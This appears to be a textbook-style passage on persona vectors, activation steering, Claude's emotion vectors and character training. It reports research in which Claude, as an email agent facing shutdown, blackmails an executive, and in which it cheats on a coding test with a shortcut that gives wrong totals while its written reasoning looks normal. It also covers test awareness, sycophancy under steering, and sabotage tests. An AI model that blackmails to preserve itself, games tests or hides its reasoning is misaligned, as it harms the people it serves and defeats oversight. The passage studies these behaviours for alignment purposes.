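That is closer to flattery than to frankness, so the shop has a warning before any customer has asked a question.

The shop could also steer the model, which means adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs. Subtracting v from (3, 4, 1) leaves (1, 3, −1), with a projection of 1, and the model continues computing from the altered numbers. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights, but it requires access to the activations, which companies that sell the use of their models don't usually give customers.

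### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic turned this method into a routine for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Given a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, a language model writes pairs of system prompts that encourage and discourage the trait, along with questions likely to bring it out. The target model answers every question with every prompt, and a judge model scores the replies. The researchers discard replies that don't match their prompt, then use subtraction to get one vector for each layer.

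*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later added vectors from the routine to bring out sycophancy and hallucination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests subtracting such vectors to suppress traits that further training has introduced by accident.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested whether each vector works like a slider for one trait, using 53 traits in two open models. They increased the steering strength in steps from 0 to 2.5, and a judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. They counted a trait as a default if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. They called most of the rest intractable.

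| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: default / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: default / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Teaching young children (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Behaving as a clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General, such as sarcasm (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |

A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, and those seven included all six of the models' default traits. An overlap that complete would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training sets the defaults and that steering works on departures from them.

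The second half of that conclusion is weaker. A trait that already scores 92 can gain at most 8 points, too few to count as steerable. Subtracting the vectors would better test whether defaults resist steering, but the experiment used no negative strengths.

Vectors for different traits can also interfere with one another. Zeng and colleagues added vectors for general traits to Qwen3-8B two at a time, in all 171 combinations. Two steerable traits sometimes weakened each other, but this never happened when one of the pair was a default trait.

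The missing nineteenth trait for gpt-oss-20b is evil. The model refused to write evil replies, so there were none to average into a vector. But a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model did produce the trait in the original, and the remaining refusals appeared in its written reasoning. Failing to find a vector by prompting is therefore poor evidence that a model can't show a trait.

### Reading a prompt in advance

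Persona vectors would help a prompt engineer most if they could replace some of the trial and error. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a tool for this purpose for people who design their own chatbots. It projects the last token of the user's system prompt onto vectors for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and charts the results before the chatbot has said anything.

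In a trial with online volunteers, users misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. But Karny and colleagues counted a guess as wrong when it disagreed with the projection, so if the projection was wrong, a user who understood the chatbot correctly would have been marked as mistaken. The chart made users trust their chatbots more but did not change how they revised their prompts. More trust is an improvement only if the readings are accurate, and checking that requires comparing them with the chatbots' replies.

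Anthropic made such a comparison in its research on emotion concepts, where the behaviour at stake was blackmail.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

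The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one check, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varies between prompts. The readings just before Claude's reply changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Swapping "please" for "I order you" changes more of the text but much less of the meaning.

The researchers then measured Claude's preferences by having it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converting the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities that raised the "blissful" reading tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that raised "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that raises the chance of Claude choosing it from an evenly matched pair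 from 50% to 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which reduces that chance from 50% to 15%.

In the blackmail test, Claude plays an AI agent that manages a company's email. It learns that an executive is about to shut it down or restrict it, and that he is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings before the reply began. This suggests that the readings can predict behaviour, but the evidence is thin because all 50 runs of a version share the same reading at that point, so the 300 runs provide only six readings.

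Steering gave much stronger evidence. Each steering push was about 5% of the usual size of the activations. The table includes a second test, in which Claude had to write a program that summed long lists of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. Claude could cheat by noticing that the numbers in each test list were evenly spaced and using a shortcut that gives wrong totals for other lists.

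| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, which suggests that not just any push of this size would have upset the model's judgement. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger Claude told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

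When Claude cheated after a push towards "desperate", its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A prompt engineer who read the transcript would have seen nothing wrong. A related reason for Anthropic's interest in reading activations is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

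Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person influenced by an emotion and is partly caused by these internal representations. They decline to conclude that Claude feels anything. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, which matters for anyone hoping to diagnose a model's mood. The model uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of the user, characters in stories and itself. It may still keep track of an emotion over a conversation by looking back at earlier tokens, and the researchers can't rule out a lasting state that their method missed.

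### What the name of a direction leaves out

Researchers name a direction after the trait they asked for, but subtraction captures everything that differed between the two sets of texts. If the furniture shop's flattering replies also had more exclamation marks, v is partly a direction for exclamation marks. Using several prompts and many questions averages out chance differences in wording, but not a difference that appears in every pair.

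*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes one of the descriptions it used to find a vector for evil. The character, Alex, speaks with "a quiet malice" and treats every action as a move on a chessboard. Someone who falsifies safety records to avoid paperwork is also doing evil, but is nothing like Alex. A vector built from texts about Alex might detect villains in thrillers but miss someone falsifying records.

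The choice of opposite matters too. To find empathy, Karny and colleagues contrasted compassionate replies with ones that dismissed the person's feelings as irrelevant. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* contrasted its unwanted traits with ordinary helpfulness. If Karny and colleagues had done the same, they would have got a different vector and could still have called it "empathy". Zeng and colleagues cite a mathematical version of this worry, a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are non-identifiable, which generally means that the evidence fits more than one answer.

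Steering a model with a vector doesn't settle what the vector should be called. The "desperate" vector increases cheating, but it also makes Claude more likely to write "urgent" and "bankrupt", and in one version of the blackmail test the agent has seven minutes left. The vector may track time pressure rather than desperation. Researchers could build one vector from stories about cheerful cooks with ten minutes to finish a wedding cake, and another from stories about people with no hope and plenty of time. If the first increased cheating and the second didn't, "hurried" would be the better name. A prompt engineer would then remove deadlines from an agent's instructions instead of trying to reassure it.

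Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors probably still contain some incidental features of the stories. Their Tylenol check rules out the simplest explanation, that the vectors respond only to emotional words, but it doesn't distinguish fear from a more general alertness to danger.

### Should people be nice to AI agents?

In October 2026, IBTimes UK ran a headline in which technology reporters warned that rude treatment could make AI agents "panic". This warning is useful only if rudeness changes something like the "desperate" reading enough to make the agent's work worse.

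The steering experiments support the second step, at least for large changes. They don't test the first, because nobody insulted Claude and measured the result. In Sofroniew and colleagues' transcripts, "desperate" rose when a program failed its tests and when Claude had used up much of its token budget. "Panicked" rose when an interface stopped responding or when the data contradicted itself. In one case, Claude had to make somebody a moderator and found that the user didn't exist. These problems came from the task, and wording the request politely would not have prevented them.

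If kindness did work through these vectors, it might have a drawback. Steering Claude towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. One user in the tests believed that his paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested that he was remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the rest, but when steered strongly towards "loving", it told him not to fear his gift.

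The experiments on politeness found no consistent benefit on short questions, and this research gives little reason to expect a large one on long tasks. It better supports giving the agent an acceptable way to stop when it can't complete a task. The furniture shop's delivery agent should have an instruction such as "If no delivery date fits, tell the customer and stop." The shop could test both ideas by giving the agent possible and impossible bookings, each from a polite and a rude customer, and counting how often it invents a date.

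There are other reasons to be polite. In *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, Regev (2026) argues that the case for politeness "has nothing to do with the AI", so measuring Claude's activations could not refute it.

### Training a character

Steering affects a model only while somebody applies it, so developers who want a lasting character use post-training. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and plays a large part in Claude's training, though the company says Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

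*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas. The tests gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In most of the training data, an AI resisted a similar temptation, but in the last set, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
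|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists and reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The 30 million tokens of good conduct in the second row made surprisingly little difference. To get the better examples in the third row, the researchers added instructions about ethics to the system prompt while Claude wrote its replies, then deleted the instructions before training on those replies. Prompt engineering produced the reasoning that training then made part of the model. The wording of the advice mattered just as much. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

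The advice training is the most interesting case because it carried over from giving advice in a chat to a very different task, running a company's email with nobody watching. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the audit results, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the model trained on them was much safer than it was.

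Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large mixture of the two cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the text was about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Some of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries and handling self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether these psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. A good control would be stories about kind AIs that don't show these skills.

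Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had also seen training improve results on one test and little else, and whose successes came from older Claude models. Together, the two accounts suggest that training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but that nobody can yet assume it has done so without testing the model in situations far from the training data.

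### One persona or several

If a single persona were behind all of a model's prompts, changing it in one place should change it everywhere. Training on advice came close to doing this, and so did post-training as a whole. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 had more "brooding" and "reflective" activity after post-training, and less "playful" and "enthusiastic" activity. The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally charged questions, with a correlation of 0.90.

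Other results fit the idea badly. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then relied less on the character Anthropic had trained and more on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a gap that persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), based on 300,000 conversations, reports that the values Claude expresses vary with both model and language. Differences between models are unsurprising because each gets its own character training, but changing the language doesn't change the weights.

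Sofroniew and colleagues compare a language model to an author and Claude to a character the author is writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the range of possible characters with vectors for 240 traits, such as "speculative" and "acerbic". Sofroniew and colleagues read this line of research as suggesting that post-training moves the model towards one region of a range it already had, rather than building an assistant from nothing. On this view, training can make one character by far the most likely, but a prompt can still bring out another.

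Companies often choose their own name for an assistant. The result with Sonnet 4 suggests that this choice can affect safety, though prompt engineers may regard it as branding. If the furniture shop builds its assistant on Claude and calls it Sofie, it should run its evaluations with "Sofie" in the system prompt.
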